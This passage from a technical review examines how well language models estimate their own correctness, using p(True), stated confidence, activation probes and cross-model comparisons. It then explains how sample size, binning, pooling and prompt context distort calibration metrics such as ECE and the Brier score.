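p(True) requires a second pass through the model, so it needs to do better than the first-pass probabilities to justify the extra computation. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (Phalod, 2026) tested this with five small models on multiple-choice questions from ARC-Challenge, a set of difficult science questions, and TruthfulQA, which covers common misconceptions. The models chose the option whose text had the highest average log-probability per token, then judged that choice with p(True). The table gives the AUROC of p(True) and of two first-pass scores, one based on average log-probabilities and one on summed log-probabilities.

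| Model | ARC: average | ARC: p(True) | ARC: sum | TruthfulQA: average | TruthfulQA: p(True) | TruthfulQA: sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.555 | 0.886 | 0.753 | 0.593 | 0.667 | 0.742 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.557 | 0.765 | 0.693 | 0.611 | 0.548 | 0.634 |
| Phi-2 | 0.547 | 0.759 | 0.693 | 0.590 | 0.608 | 0.659 |
| TinyLlama-1.1B | 0.484 | 0.525 | 0.537 | 0.562 | 0.363 | 0.503 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B | 0.511 | 0.463 | 0.533 | 0.614 | 0.494 | 0.578 |

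On ARC-Challenge, p(True) was clearly useful for three of the five models. With an accepted error rate of 10%, Qwen2.5-7B could answer 46% of the questions using p(True), but only 0.9% using the average score. On TruthfulQA, summed log-probabilities beat p(True) for every model and didn't require a second pass. TinyLlama's p(True) was worse than chance on that dataset, giving the right answer the higher score in only 36% of pairs of a right and a wrong answer. The wording of the check also mattered. A prompt that asked Qwen2.5-1.5B to audit the answer raised its AUROC on TruthfulQA from 0.548 to 0.620.

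Phalod tentatively suggests that a model can notice a slip in its reasoning more easily than a false belief. A model that has learned a misconception is likely to repeat it when it checks the answer. But the two question sets differ in other ways, and the gain on ARC-Challenge may have a simpler cause. As in the SGLang example, average log-probability can select an answer that the model would rarely write by itself, so some of the errors that p(True) caught may be errors of the selection rule. The comparison with summed log-probabilities is also imperfect, because that score sometimes selects a different answer and the study graded it on the answers it selected.

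A much smaller experiment is more favourable to asking the model how confident it is. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (Meyer, Rossi and colleagues, 2026) tested two models on the same 100 trivia questions. Stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.956 for one model and 0.937 for the other, while agreement with three further samples had 0.765 and 0.790. All the samples agreed on four of the first model's nine errors and two of the second's eight, so agreement could not have flagged these. Stated confidence may have contained information that agreement lacked, but with so few errors, a different result on one or two could change the figures considerably.

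### Does reasoning reveal a confidence signal?

DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B did badly in Phalod's test, but it normally reasons before it answers, and the test used only the probability of its next token. In *Read Your Own Mind*, Podolak and Verma (2025) tested a larger related model, DeepSeek-R1-32B, on 270 questions about facts and mathematics. The model gave an answer and a confidence percentage, either immediately or after reasoning for a set length. If it stopped reasoning before that length, the researchers added "Wait," and let it continue.

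Without reasoning, the stated confidence was barely better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.56. It reached about 0.80 after a few hundred tokens of reasoning and 0.85 after about 3,400. Part of this improvement could reflect better answers to the mathematics questions. The factual questions are more informative, because about 200 tokens of reasoning raised accuracy there only from 51% to 53%, while AUROC rose from 0.66 to 0.84. Semantic entropy, computed from ten short answers to each question, reached an AUROC of 0.89 with a similar number of tokens.

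The researchers then tested whether the confidence signal was visible in the reasoning text. A second model, GPT-4o-mini, read the reasoning without the final answer, listed the candidate answers it mentioned and estimated how likely DeepSeek was to choose each one. The entropy of these estimates served as GPT-4o-mini's confidence score. With the longest reasoning, this score detected wrong answers almost as well as DeepSeek's own percentage (AUROC 0.841 against 0.851).

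Podolak and Verma conclude that the model has no hidden sense of its own uncertainty that it can report directly. They think it has to write out the alternatives first, and its percentage then summarizes them. The experiment supports their second claim better than their first. The AUROC of 0.66 on factual questions without any reasoning suggests that the model had some information from the start. The two scores were about equally good, but their rank correlation was only 0.57, so they often differed on which answers were doubtful. DeepSeek's percentage could therefore still reflect something that the reader missed. The result does show that an outsider with access to the reasoning can do about as well as the model, at least for this model and these questions.

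### Probes on internal activations

A model may also contain signs of an error that it never puts into words. Researchers look for them with probes, which are small classifiers that take a model's internal activations as input. At each layer, the network represents every token as a list of numbers, $h$, often several thousand long. A linear probe turns this list into a probability that the answer is right:

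$$\hat{p} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}$$

The researchers fit the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ on answers already marked right or wrong, and leave the language model unchanged.

Ashuach and colleagues summarize two often-cited 2024 papers on such internal signals. By their account, Ferrando and colleagues found that models encode whether they recognize the person or thing a question is about. Orgad and colleagues found that information about truth is concentrated in particular tokens, and that a model may encode the right answer even when it writes a wrong one. Agolli reports that, for one model and one dataset, a probe on the answer's tokens scored 0.85 at separating right from wrong answers, while asking the model whether its answer was true scored 0.74.

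Such a gap suggests that the activations contain more information than the model's own verdict. But the probe was trained on answers marked right or wrong, and it may have learned mainly which kinds of questions are hard for the model. In 2025, Tamoyan and colleagues reported that a linear probe can predict whether a model will recall a fact correctly, while Seo and colleagues attributed much of the accuracy of such probes to superficial patterns in the questions. Ashuach and colleagues found support for both views. On factual questions, much of the signal remained when they reduced the questions to their names and nouns, so it came largely from how familiar the subject was.

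Chi and colleagues (2025) found that when a model gave a wrong answer because it had recalled false information, its internal states looked the same as for a right answer. Yax and colleagues would expect this if the model held the false belief as firmly as a true one. If this result holds generally, probes can detect that a model is guessing, but not that it has learned something false.

Even when a probe works, the model may not use the information it extracts, because researchers train the probe separately and the network need not perform the same calculation. For example, suppose the final activations differ between right and wrong answers in a way that raises every token's logit by the same amount. A probe could detect this, but the output probabilities would stay the same because softmax depends only on the differences between logits. Later layers can also fail to use a pattern in an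 earlier one. Ashuach and colleagues describe their evidence as correlational and propose testing whether changing the signal changes the answers.

A model's ability to report on its activations also seems limited. Lindsey (2025) inserted representations of known concepts into models' internal states and asked the models about those states. The most capable models succeeded on about 20% of trials under the best conditions.

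Models don't always act on the confidence they state. *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough* (2025) describes models that bet against their own confident predictions in a simulated market, failed to look things up when their confidence was low, and, when a user challenged their answers, gave up confident ones but kept doubtful ones. Better calibrated models were sometimes less consistent than weaker ones. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) found a closer link between stated confidence and behaviour in a test where models could abstain, but that confidence reflected how committed the model was to its answer more than whether the answer was right. The two studies used different tasks, but neither supports treating stated confidence as a direct measure of how likely an answer is to be right.

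### Does a model predict its own errors better than another model does?

Kadavath and colleagues recognized that p(IK) might measure how hard a question is in general, so they compared two 12-billion-parameter models, A and B, with the same design but different training text. Each model was slightly more confident on the trivia questions that only it got right than on those that only the other got right. On the 650 questions that only A got right, the average p(IK) was 0.463 for A and 0.409 for B. On the 826 that only B got right, it was 0.408 for A and 0.477 for B.

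Each model was also trained to predict the other's results. B predicted its own results better than A predicted them, with an AUROC of 0.872 against 0.846, but both models predicted A's results equally well (0.863).

Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Correctness Models*, repeated the comparison with Qwen2.5-72B and Llama3-70B on MMLU. When the models could see the answers, Qwen predicted Llama's errors better than Llama did, but this reveals little about self-knowledge because Qwen could identify more of the right answers. In a fairer test, the models saw only the question. Llama correctly predicted whether it would be right in 77.6% of cases, and Qwen correctly predicted whether Llama would be right in 78.2%. The researchers conclude that models have little or no privileged information about their own correctness. These figures are weak evidence for that, though, because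 Llama got about 78% of MMLU questions right, so always predicting "right" would have been about as accurate as either model.

Ashuach and colleagues replied in April 2026 that such comparisons can hide privileged information, because models often fail on the same questions. They trained probes on the last token of the question, before the model began its answer, using three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. On complete test sets, a model's own activations had no reliable advantage over other models' activations for predicting its errors. Gemma-2-9B's own activations predicted its errors slightly better, but they were usually also the best outside predictor for the other two models, so they may have represented the questions better.

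On factual questions where one model was right and the other wrong, probes of a model's own layers had a small advantage over outside probes, which was statistically significant for all three models on all three datasets. With the larger Qwen3-32B added as an outside predictor, the advantage on TriviaQA, averaged over layers, was 0.034 in AUROC for Gemma, 0.018 for Llama and 0.015 for Qwen2.5-7B. It was close to zero in the early layers and grew in later ones, where models are thought to retrieve facts from memory. In mathematics there was no advantage, and on one of the two datasets the outside probes usually did better.

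The advantage is real but of little practical use. The published differences imply that, on the factual questions where the models disagreed, probes on a model's own activations had an average AUROC of only about 0.50 to 0.57, whereas Gemma's probes scored about 0.75 to 0.79 on all factual questions. Probes on other models can therefore detect most of what a probe on the model itself can. Probes on the other model's activations are also at a disadvantage on the questions where the models disagreed, because any sign that the other model will succeed leads to the wrong prediction. This may explain some of the measured advantage, but only if the other model's activations reveal something about its own success.

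Stated confidence shows even less sign of private information. *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition* (Moran and Whiting, 2026) found that a model's estimate of a question's difficulty predicted other models' performance about as well as its own. Mathematics appeared to be an exception only because reasoning models solved the problem when asked how confident they were. Preliminary results for 19 frontier models in *LLM Metacognition*, a research post from Pareto.AI, suggest that the models share a rule of thumb about difficulty that is only weakly related to how well they do.

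The evidence is more divided on whether models are better than other models at predicting their own behaviour in general. Binder and colleagues (2024) found that models trained on their own behaviour predicted it better than other models did, but Agolli notes that this held only for simple tasks. *Would this change your answer?* used the same design to test whether models could predict how changes to a prompt would affect their answers, and found that Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B each predicted the other as well as itself. The clearest positive result is the advantage that *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* found for models' explanations of their own answers, which held even against explanations from stronger models. The advantage also held for Gemma 3 models, which don't reason before answering, so access to private reasoning can't fully explain it.

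The few positive results for errors show small effects, which fit a simple explanation. Whether a model has memorized a fact depends on its training text, so its activations can contain a little information that other models lack, whereas the difficulty of a mathematics problem depends mostly on the problem itself, which every model is given. The negative results cover more models and methods, but most come from comparisons in which difficulty shared across models could hide a small effect. They make a large private signal unlikely, at least in the models tested, but don't rule out a small one.

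If private information adds so little, a developer may do better with an outside predictor trained on many marked answers. Xiao and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on the combined results of eight models. For Llama3-70B's answers to MMLU questions, this predictor had an AUROC of 0.849, compared with 0.584 for Llama's own p(True). It also predicted Qwen3-8B's errors better than a version trained only on Qwen3-8B's own results (0.867 against 0.835), though it was trained on about eight times as many marked answers. It worked on models that were not in its training data, but transferred less well to other questions. On TriviaQA, it ranked answers as well as a predictor trained on that dataset, but its calibration was worse, with an ECE of 0.105 against 0.023. Recalibrating it on 5% of the TriviaQA data reduced the ECE to 0.031.

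## Why do small samples and the choice of metric distort calibration results?

Xiao and colleagues report that recalibration lowered an ECE from 0.105 to 0.031. Both figures are estimates, because a score's true calibration error depends on all the questions of a given kind that the model might get, and researchers can mark its answers to only a sample of them.

### How many answers does a test need?

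Suppose a perfectly calibrated model gives $n$ answers with confidence $c$. The share of right answers varies from sample to sample around $c$, with a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{c(1-c)}{n}}$$

If a calibrated model gives 100 answers with 0.9 confidence, the standard error of its measured accuracy is 0.03. The model will usually get between 84 and 96 of them right, so a tester who counts 85 correct answers can't yet call it overconfident. Halving the standard error takes four times as many answers.

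ECE makes the problem worse, because chance gaps above and below the diagonal add up instead of cancelling. Take 200 answers with confidence near 0.7, in ten bins of 20. The standard error in each bin is 0.10, and a normally distributed error has an average absolute size of about 0.8 standard errors. The ECE will therefore be about 0.08 even though the model is perfectly calibrated. With $N$ answers in $M$ equally full bins, chance alone produces an ECE of roughly

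$$0.8\sqrt{\frac{c(1-c)\,M}{N}}$$

With 2,000 answers this falls to 0.026, and with 20,000 to 0.008.

This upward bias matters less when a model is badly miscalibrated, because chance then rarely reverses the sign of the gap between confidence and accuracy. *The Confidence Trap* (2026) drew 100 random subsets of each of several sizes from a 771-item test of gender bias. The average ECE was 0.263 with 50 items and 0.240 with 500, so the upward bias was small. The standard deviation fell from 0.038 to 0.008, partly because subsets of 500 out of 771 items overlap heavily. Independent samples of that size would have a standard deviation of about 0.013.

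When the true error is small, the bias can make up most of the measured error. In *V-ECE*, Berta, Braun and colleagues (2026) took the predictions of 176 two-class models and simulated new outcomes from known probabilities, so they knew each model's true calibration error. The median true error was 0.012. Most methods that fit and measure the error on the same data, as binned ECE does, overestimated it in 69% to 98% of the trials, even with test sets of about 900 to 10,000 cases.

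Some studies of language models use far smaller samples. *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* (2026) had only 40 to 50 usable answers for each amount of reasoning it tested. It found an ECE of 0.044 with no reasoning and 0.050 with a medium amount. The standard deviation between runs for the medium amount was 0.049, so the paper rightly treats the two results as indistinguishable.

Checking whether high confidence is justified takes especially many test questions. A model that gets 1% of its high-confidence answers wrong still has a 5% chance of getting 299 in a row right. A tester therefore needs about 300 answers without an error to conclude, at the usual 95% level, that the error rate is below 1%, and about 3,000 to conclude that it is below 0.1%. If one answer is wrong, the 1% threshold requires about 470 answers instead of 300. Only high-confidence answers count, so if they make up a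 tenth of the model's answers, the model has to answer ten times as many questions.

The textbook interval, the observed share of wrong answers plus or minus two standard errors, fails when a sample contains no wrong answers. If a model answers all 300 questions correctly, the estimated standard error is zero, so the interval has no width and wrongly implies certainty that the model never errs. *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (2026) warns that such intervals can be too narrow when the true share is close to 0 or 1.

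### What bins hide

Binning can also make the measured error too low. Suppose a bin has 100 answers at 0.62 confidence, of which 78 are right, and 100 at 0.78, of which 62 are right. The bin's average confidence and accuracy are both 0.70, so it shows no gap, but both scores are off by 0.16. Kumar, Liang and Ma (2019) prove in *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* that, apart from sampling noise, binning can lower the measured error but not raise it. They also show that for any choice of bins, there is a case where the binned error is 0 and the true error is at least 0.49.

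They looked for the same effect in an image classifier recalibrated with Platt scaling, which fits an S-shaped curve to the scores. With 15 bins, a common choice, its calibration error on 25,000 images seemed to be about 0.02. With more bins it was at least twice as high, and the increase was statistically significant. Their main measure squares the gaps before averaging, but they found the same pattern with ECE.

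More bins therefore reduce the cancelling but increase the noise, and no number of bins is right for every dataset. *Calibration without Ground Truth* repeats its measurements with 10 bins, 15 bins and the cube root of the number of answers, which gives 10 bins for 1,000 answers but 5 for 200. *Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty* (2026) uses ECE-sweep, which adds bins as long as accuracy rises from each bin to the next. The idea is that a drop in accuracy at higher confidence is probably noise, which is reasonable unless the model really is less accurate when more confident.

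The width of the bins also affects calibration results. With ten bins of equal width, a model that nearly always gives a confidence above 0.9 has almost all its answers in one bin. Bins with equal numbers of answers would separate 0.91 from 0.99. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) asked language models to recommend items such as toys and checked whether the items existed in the catalogue. Average stated confidence stayed between 67% and 86% across twelve combinations of model and catalogue, while the share of real items ranged from 39.0% to 99.4%. In ten of the twelve, the ECE equalled the difference between average confidence and accuracy, so dividing the answers into bins added no information. Whether a model looked overconfident depended mostly on the catalogue.

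### A small change can move ECE from 0 to 0.5

ECE can mislead even with unlimited data. *A Unifying Theory of Distance from Calibration* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2022) shows this with two equally common cases, one positive and one negative. For a language model, these could be a question it always gets right and one it always gets wrong. If its confidence is 0.5 on both, half of its answers are right, so the ECE is 0.

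If the two scores move slightly apart in the wrong direction, to 0.49 for the right answer and 0.51 for the wrong one, the ECE jumps to 0.51, because every answer at 0.49 is right and every answer at 0.51 is wrong. If they move in the right direction instead, as in Błasiok and colleagues' example, the ECE is still 0.49. Yet this second change is an improvement, because the right answer now has the higher score and the Brier score falls from 0.25 to 0.24.

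Grouping scores into bins doesn't solve this, because the result depends on the number of bins. An odd number of equal-width bins puts both scores in the middle bin and gives an ECE of 0, while an even number puts a boundary between them at 0.5 and gives an ECE of about 0.5. Błasiok and colleagues cite two earlier studies in which the number of bins changed which of two real models looked better calibrated.

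They suggest measuring how far the scores would have to move, on average, to become perfectly calibrated. In the example, this distance is only 0.01. It can't be computed exactly from scores and outcomes alone, but the smooth calibration error approximates it. Gopalan and Hu (2025), in *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability*, define that error as

$$\max_w \left|\,\mathbb{E}\big[w(c)\,(y-c)\big]\right|$$

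The weight $w(c)$ lies between −1 and 1, and the weights at any two scores can differ by no more than the scores themselves. Without this second condition, $w$ could jump from −1 at 0.49 to 1 at 0.51, so the formula would give ECE. The condition reduces the error in the example from 0.49 to 0.005.

Testers who want to keep bins can shift all the boundaries by a random amount and add the average bin width to the measured calibration error. Błasiok and colleagues show that this gives an upper bound on the distance from perfect calibration, but with ten bins the added width is 0.1, more than many of the errors people want to measure. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) instead reports several measures: the Brier score, the signed difference between average confidence and accuracy, a ten-bin ECE and a smoothed ECE.

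### Pooled datasets and unchosen options

Suppose a model gives every answer a confidence of 0.8 and gets 90% right on an easy dataset but 70% on a hard one. The ECE is 0.10 on each. If the datasets are equally large, pooling them gives an ECE of 0. If the easy one has 9,000 questions and the hard one 1,000, the pooled accuracy is 88% and the model looks underconfident, which would mislead anyone using it on hard questions. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) found a similar pattern in commercial models, which were most overconfident on difficult tests and substantially underconfident on easy ones.

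*Testing-Driven Reliability Audit of Trajectory-Based Early Outcome Prediction for LLM Agents* (2026) gives an example from programs that predict early whether an AI agent will succeed. After a correction for how common each outcome was, the pooled calibration gaps were 0.017 for predictions of success and 0.042 for predictions of failure, but three groups within them had gaps between 0.105 and 0.142. Independent tests of Jev likewise found a calibration error of 0.028 with all datasets pooled but 0.061 per dataset.

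With fixed bins, the pooled ECE cannot exceed the average of the separate datasets' ECEs, weighted by dataset size. But part of the difference may be noise, because splitting the data leaves fewer answers in each bin. Reporting results separately also helps only if the tester picks the right groups. *Discovery of Hidden Miscalibration Regimes* (2026) therefore uses a model's internal representations of the questions to search for unlabelled regions of over- and underconfidence.

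The ECE also depends on whether the tester checks only the model's chosen answer or every option. Suppose a model always gives its chosen option a probability of 0.97 and the other three 0.01 each, but its choice is right 85% of the time and each of the others is right 5% of the time. The ECE of the chosen answers is 0.12. If the tester counts all four options, as OpenAI did in its diagrams for GPT-4, the ECE is (0.12 + 3 × 0.04)/4 = 0.06. With ten options and the same accuracy and top probability, it would be 0.024.

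Checking calibration only for the top answer can miss important errors. Kumar and colleagues imagine a medical system that gives a patient a 50% chance of a benign tumour, a 10% chance of an aggressive cancer and a 40% chance of some other condition. If half of the patients given these probabilities have the benign tumour, the top answer is calibrated, even if 30% have the aggressive cancer.

### Accuracy and comparisons between models

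If two models give every answer a confidence $q$, the one with the higher accuracy $a$ will usually get better calibration results. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Calibration Rankings Reverse*, give the formulas for this case:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = |a-q|, \qquad \mathrm{BS} = q^2 + a(1-2q)$$

If a model gives every answer a confidence of $q = 0.9$, raising its accuracy from 60% to 80% lowers the ECE from 0.30 to 0.10 and the Brier score from 0.33 to 0.17. The more accurate model's confidence scores are closer to its accuracy, so a user can rely on them more, but the improvement isn't evidence that the model is better at judging its own answers.

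To separate calibration from accuracy, Yang and colleagues compared open-weight models after making their accuracy equal in three ways. One method keeps only the questions that both models got right or both got wrong. Another gives the more accurate model's wrong answers more weight and its right answers less, until its weighted accuracy matches the other model's. The third has both models rate the same pool of answers. Depending on the method and the confidence score, the winner changed in up to 53% of comparisons between small and large models, and in up to 65% of comparisons between models with and without reasoning. The model with the lower ordinary ECE won under all three methods in only 28% of 120 comparisons.

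The first two adjustments have a serious drawback because they select or weight answers by whether they were right. Suppose model A is always 90% confident and right 90% of the time, while model B is always 60% confident and right 60% of the time. Both are perfectly calibrated. To bring A's accuracy down to 60%, the second method gives each of its wrong answers a weight of 4 and each right answer a weight of two thirds. This raises A's ECE from 0 to 0.30, so A scores worse than B only because its original accuracy was higher. The adjusted figures are useful for comparing how confident two models are in their right and wrong answers, but they no longer measure calibration on the original questions.

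### The remedies on one set of answers

A hypothetical set of 200 free-text answers can be used to compare the proposed remedies. A model gives 100 of them a confidence of 0.7, and 72 are right. It gives the other 100 a confidence of 0.99, and 96 are right.

| Method | Result | What a tester would conclude |
|---|---|---|
| ECE with two equal-width bins | 0.005 | Almost perfect calibration |
| ECE with a bin for each score | 0.025 | Good calibration |
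| Debiased squared error | −0.0006 | No sign of miscalibration |
| Exact 95% intervals for accuracy | 62–81% and 90.1–98.9% | Probably overconfident at 0.99 |
| Brier score | 0.121 (constant score: 0.134) | More informative than a constant |
| Decision test with costly errors | Expected loss 3, actual loss 6 | Unsafe for this use |
| Calibrated size ratio | 2.47 | Overconfident |
| ECUAS₀ | 0.416 (constant score: 0.453) | Useful, but worth recalibrating |

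With two bins, both groups fall into the upper one and their calibration errors partly cancel. A perfectly calibrated model with the same scores would get an ECE of about 0.022 on average, so the ECE of 0.025 is no cause for alarm. The problem is at 0.99 confidence, where the model made four errors instead of the expected one. A calibrated model would make four or more only 1.8% of the time.

**Debiased estimators** subtract the part of the error that chance should produce. For the squared error, Kumar and colleagues use

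$$\sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}\left[(c_k-\mathrm{acc}_k)^2 - \frac{\mathrm{acc}_k(1-\mathrm{acc}_k)}{n_k-1}\right]$$

Without the correction, the squared error of the 200 answers is 0.00065. With it, the estimate is negative, which means that the gaps are smaller than chance would typically make them, but the noisy group at 0.7 affects this result more than the more worrying group at 0.99. Kumar and colleagues prove that, with the correction, the number of answers needed grows with the square root of the number of bins instead of the number itself. The correction doesn't reveal errors that cancel within a bin.

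Berta and colleagues prove that no method can remove the bias entirely, even in a very simple setting. Their own estimator, V-ECE, tends to underestimate the error instead. It fits a recalibration function on four fifths of the answers and tests it on the rest. V-ECE counts $y-c$ for each answer whose score the function would raise and $c-y$ for each answer whose score it would lower. A function that changes scores in the wrong direction reduces the total, so on average the estimate can't exceed the true error. In the two-class simulations, the median estimate was 84% of the true value.

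Confidence intervals show how much uncertainty remains in a calibration result. For the 100 answers at 0.99, the textbook interval for accuracy runs from 92.2% to 99.8% and includes 99%, while the exact binomial interval just excludes it. With two groups to check, this result justifies grading more answers given at 0.99 confidence but doesn't yet prove overconfidence. Intervals for the calibration error itself are harder to compute. *A Confidence Interval for the $\ell_2$ Expected Calibration Error* (2024) derives one for the squared error, but the choice of bins still leaves some bias. Resampling the data many times can also give an interval that doesn't contain the original estimate, as *Calibration without Ground Truth* (2026) notes for a smoothed ECE.

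**Proper scoring rules** such as the Brier score are averages over answers, so their standard errors are easy to compute. Here the model's Brier score is 0.014 better than if it had always reported 0.84, with a standard error of 0.007 for the difference. But replacing its confidence scores of 0.7 and 0.99 with the observed accuracies would improve the Brier score by less than 0.001, so someone who looked only at the Brier score would miss the problem at 0.99.

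**Decision calibration** concerns the decisions users make with the scores. In *Calibrating Predictions to Decisions*, Zhao, Kim and colleagues (2021) require that, for every user in a chosen set, the average loss computed from the predictions equals the actual average loss. Suppose a wrong answer adds a loss of 1 and passing a question to a human adds 0.02. The user accepts the answers scored 0.99 and passes on the rest, expecting a loss of 1 from wrong answers and 2 from the questions passed on, or 3 in total. The actual total is 6, because 4 of the accepted answers are wrong, and passing on all 200 questions would have given a loss of only 4. If passing on a question adds 0.5 instead, the user accepts every answer and expects a loss of 31, close to the actual 32.

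Zhao and colleagues prove that calibration of the top answer is exactly what users need if they only choose between accepting an answer and abstaining. A doctor choosing among treatments needs more than the top answer to be calibrated. Calibrating the full distribution would serve every decision, but testing it can require a huge amount of data because few cases share the same set of probabilities. The test becomes feasible when it covers only decisions with a limited number of actions.

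A low ECE does limit the harm from miscalibrated scores. Gopalan and Hu show that relying on them loses at most twice the true ECE per decision, as a share of the difference between the best and worst possible payoffs. For a true ECE of 0.025, the limit is 5% of that difference, which can still be a large loss when the stakes are high. If the payoffs differ by €1 million, the limit is €50,000 per decision.

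**The calibrated size ratio (CSR)** concentrates on confident errors. Martin-Maroto, Abderrahaman-Elena and de Polavieja (2026), in *Beyond ECE*, define it as

$$\mathrm{CSR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{\text{wrong answers}} \frac{1}{1-c_i}$$

A calibrated score has an expected CSR of 1. A CSR of 10 means a calibrated model would need about ten times as many answers to produce such errors. In a set of 1,000 answers, one error at a confidence of 0.9999 adds 10 to the CSR but at most 0.001 to the ECE. Martin-Maroto and colleagues also tested recalibration on 15 datasets. The CSR was more than one standard deviation above 1 on six datasets with the original scores, three after Platt scaling and eleven after isotonic regression, which can assign a confidence of exactly 1.

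For the 200 answers, the four errors at 0.99 contribute 2.00 of the CSR of 2.47, and the 28 errors at 0.7 contribute 0.47. The standard deviation for a calibrated model is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sqrt{\sum_i \frac{c_i}{1-c_i}} = 0.50$$

The result is therefore 2.9 standard deviations above 1, which the paper's formula converts to a "risk probability" of 99.8%. That name is misleading, because the figure is the chance that a calibrated model would get a lower CSR, not the chance that this model is overconfident. The calculation also relies on a normal approximation that works poorly with so few expected errors. An exact calculation gives a calibrated model a 1.4% chance of a CSR this high, instead of 0.2%. A confidence of exactly 1 makes the formula undefined, and with a confidence very close to 1, a single error can determine the result.

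**Decision-theoretic evaluation** scores the answer and its confidence together. Estienne, Ernst and colleagues (2026), in *ECUASn*, assume that a user can reject an answer at some cost and will do so if the stated chance of error is higher than that cost, with a wrong answer costing 1. Because developers often don't know the cost of rejection, ECUAS averages the user's loss over all possible values. A setting $n$ determines how much weight each value gets. For free-text answers with $n = 0$, which Estienne and colleagues recommend when accepting a wrong answer would have severe consequences, the cost of one answer is

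$$(1-c) - (1-y)\ln(1-c)$$

Under ECUAS₀, a right answer at 0.99 confidence gets a penalty of 0.01 and a wrong one gets 4.62. Replacing the two confidence scores with the observed accuracies would lower ECUAS₀ for the 200 answers from 0.416 to 0.403. With $n = 1$, the formula reduces to the error rate plus the Brier score, which is 0.281 here, and the same replacement would improve it by less than 0.001. Choosing $n$ therefore means judging how bad a confident error is. Because ECUAS includes a penalty for wrong answers, a more accurate model can also score better than a better calibrated one.

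## What must a calibration benchmark fix before its scores can be compared?

Benchmark builders decide how to obtain each confidence score and how to grade each answer. These decisions can change a result far more than the choice between two ways of computing ECE.

### The same answer in different contexts

Studies disagree about whether a model's stated confidence or its token probabilities are better calibrated. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, tested how much the comparison depends on how the token probability is measured. They used five open-weight models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and questions from TriviaQA, SciQ, TruthfulQA and MMLU, for 20 combinations of model and dataset. Each model was given the prompt used by Tian and colleagues and gave a short guess with a probability that the guess was right. The researchers then kept the guess, the stated probability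 and the correctness grade fixed. They changed only the text before the guess when they computed its token score, the geometric mean of its token probabilities.

There were three such contexts:

- **Bare question:** the user's message is the question followed by "Answer:", and the model's reply starts with the guess.
- **Answer slot:** "Answer:" moves from the user's message to the start of the reply.
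- **Guess slot:** the user's message is the full prompt asking for a guess and a probability, and the reply starts with "Guess:". The model had originally written its guess in this context.

| Score for the same answers | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.433 | 0.702 |
| Token score, bare question | 0.309 | 0.568 |
| Token score, answer slot | 0.297 | 0.549 |
| Token score, guess slot | 0.308 | 0.757 |

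Stated confidence has a clearly better AUROC than the token score after a bare question, but a worse one than the token score in the guess slot. The average ECE hardly differs between the contexts because large changes in opposite directions cancel. In a typical combination of model and dataset, moving from the bare question to the guess slot changed the ECE difference between the two signals by 0.287, compared with an average difference of 0.304 with the bare question. For AUROC, the change was 0.189 and the bare-question difference was 0.145. Under each metric, the better signal changed in 8 of the 20 combinations, counting only those where the 95% intervals ruled out a tie in both contexts.

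The change of context raised ECE in some cases and lowered it in others because it also changed the level of the token score. The score averaged 0.149 after the bare question, where it was usually below the model's accuracy, and 0.732 in the guess slot, where it was above the accuracy in all 20 combinations. It therefore tends to be better calibrated after the bare question when questions are hard, and in the guess slot when they are easy. The guess slot gave better calibration in 8 of the 10 cases where accuracy was above 50%, and in none where it was below.

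Most of the change came from the instruction to answer briefly, and the request for a probability made little difference to the ranking. With "Answer:" at the start of the reply, adding the instruction to the question raised the token score's AUROC from 0.549 to 0.722, although the prompt still didn't mention confidence. This is probably because chat models tend to answer a bare question in a full sentence, so the probability of a one-word reply depends largely on style. Results with multiple-choice questions fit this explanation. Both prompts asked for a single letter, and ECE changed by at most 0.057 for four of the five models. The exception was Qwen3.5-9B, with changes of 0.148 and 0.343.

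Other decisions mattered less. Using only the first token's probability instead of the average over all tokens changed the ECE difference by about 0.06, and replacing the ten-bin ECE with another estimator changed the difference by at most 0.027 on average. The effect of context was at least as large in four bigger models with up to 72 billion parameters, but only about half as large in base models.

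Testers can also score the wrong text. If they compute the probability of the dataset's reference answer instead of the model's own, the average token score in the guess slot falls from 0.732 to 0.273. The score's AUROC rises from 0.757 to 0.783, because a model usually gives the reference answer a low probability when its own answer is wrong. The higher AUROC is useless in practice, since nobody has a reference answer for a new question. Kim and Kang therefore require the token score, the stated confidence and the verdict to refer to the model's own answer.

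Stated confidence has a similar weakness. The researchers inserted other answers after "Guess:" and had the model write only the probability. On TriviaQA, the dataset's main spelling of a right answer got 0.114 more confidence than another accepted spelling. Across all the datasets, a right answer got only 0.056 more than a plausible wrong answer from another model. When the right answer on TriviaQA used the alternative spelling, the wrong answer got 0.019 more confidence than the right one.

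Kim and Kang also checked 12 published studies that compare the two kinds of confidence, covering 15 methods. The studies fully specified where they obtained the probability for 11 of these methods. Six used a prompt that didn't ask for confidence, and five used one that did. These different prompts may partly explain the conflicting conclusions in this literature. Kim and Kang recommend measuring the score with the same prompt that people will use in practice. Recalibrating doesn't remove the need for this, because a curve fitted in one context and applied in another gave a Brier score 0.05 to 0.15 worse than a curve fitted in the context where it was applied.

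### Wrong labels look like overconfidence

A program can mark a multiple-choice answer by comparing letters, but free text needs a grader. Kim and Kang's default rule accepts an answer if it contains the reference or the reference contains it, so it would accept "New York" when the right answer is "York". Requiring an exact match avoids that mistake but rejects right answers that have an extra word. Excluding TruthfulQA, where almost no answers matched exactly, the stricter rule lowered average accuracy from 49% to 39% on the same answers.

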